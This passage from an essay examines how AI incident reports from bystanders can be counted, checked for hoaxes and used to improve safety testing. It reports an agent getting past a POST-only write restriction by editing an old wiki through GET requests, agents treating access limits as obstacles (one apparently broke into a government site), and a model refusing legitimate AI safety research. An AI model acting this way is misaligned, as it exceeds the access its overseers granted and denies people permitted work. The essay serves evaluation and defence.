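Duplicate reports also inflate a count. The OECD monitor had three entries on DseWiki, whereas the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page groups three reports under one incident. Grouping is better for counting, though a developer that wants a rate per run also has to work out how many runs were behind the incident. Duplicates can help establish what happened if they are independent. A forgery is less likely when two strangers separately saved the same text, but not when two articles rely on the same press release.

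Hoaxes are harder to deal with than duplicates because the records may be authentic. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers treaties that would restrict AI development until certain conditions were met, and warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions in place could instigate incidents. A company could similarly order an agent running on a rival's model to insult people. A log search would correctly identify the model and the account, but only the agent's instructions would show that the insults were ordered and didn't reflect the model's own tendencies.

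Honest people also make mistakes. Under the same Shamblog post, one reader accused another of being an AI agent advertising its code, and the other replied that his code repository contained proof that he was human. Errors have a large effect when genuine reports are this scarce. In the example above, 1,000 harmful acts produce four matched reports, so four hoaxes or false matches from a log search would double the apparent rate.

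### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

These problems matter much less when the question is whether a model can do something at all. One authentic case refutes the claim that it never does, however many runs have passed without the behaviour. Developers test for behaviour they can imagine, and a bystander may encounter behaviour they didn't think to test for.

The owner of an affected site may be able to spot behavior that a tester might not think to check for, and DseWiki is a good example. Browsers normally fetch pages with GET requests and submit forms with POST requests. Willison infers that OpenAI let its agents send GET requests widely but restricted POST requests to a few approved sites, on the assumption that a GET request can't change anything. UseModWiki, whose first full release dates from 2003, doesn't distinguish between the two, so an agent could save an edit just by requesting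 the right address. To catch this, a tester would have had to think of software that old. The site's owner could have found it in her server log, where a request to read a page would contain the text of an edit.

The MJ Rathbun case also suggests a new test, which is to give a model a boastful personality and then reject its work. Shambaugh found the agent's SOUL.md remarkable for how ordinary it was. It contained plain English about having strong opinions and not backing down, with no jailbreak or elaborate role-play. Someone testing a model with sophisticated attacks might not think to try this.

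Developers sometimes miss things that outsiders notice. Anthropic acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute, not its own staff, discovered that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. The institute's staff are professional testers who knew which model they were using, so a bystander would have a harder time noticing such behavior. But Wei and Heim expect some abilities to emerge only after release, when most of the people who could notice them are not testers.

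The most useful thing a developer can do with a matched report is replay the session many times from just before the harmful act, changing the instructions, the harness or the model version one at a time. The developer can then calculate how often the model repeats the act without having to estimate how many bystanders complain. If the model fills the wiki with notes in 30 of 200 replays, the rate under those conditions is about 15%. The replays don't show how often customers create those conditions. The developer can also add the scenario to its tests and run it on every later model.

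The result should also change the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers specify which events require them to reassess the case, and that they use near misses and anomalous behaviour to update their risk assessment. This seems uncommon. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that even leading firms often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation.

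A minor complaint may not get that far, because Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. That is understandable when staff are busy, but a minor incident can have the same cause as a serious one. An agent that leaves hospital notes on a stranger's wiki and one that breaks into a government site for Medicare statistics may both be treating limits on their access as obstacles to a research task. A developer could replay the bird wiki session a few hundred times at little cost, and in some replays have the wiki block DataHelper's account to see what the agent tries next.
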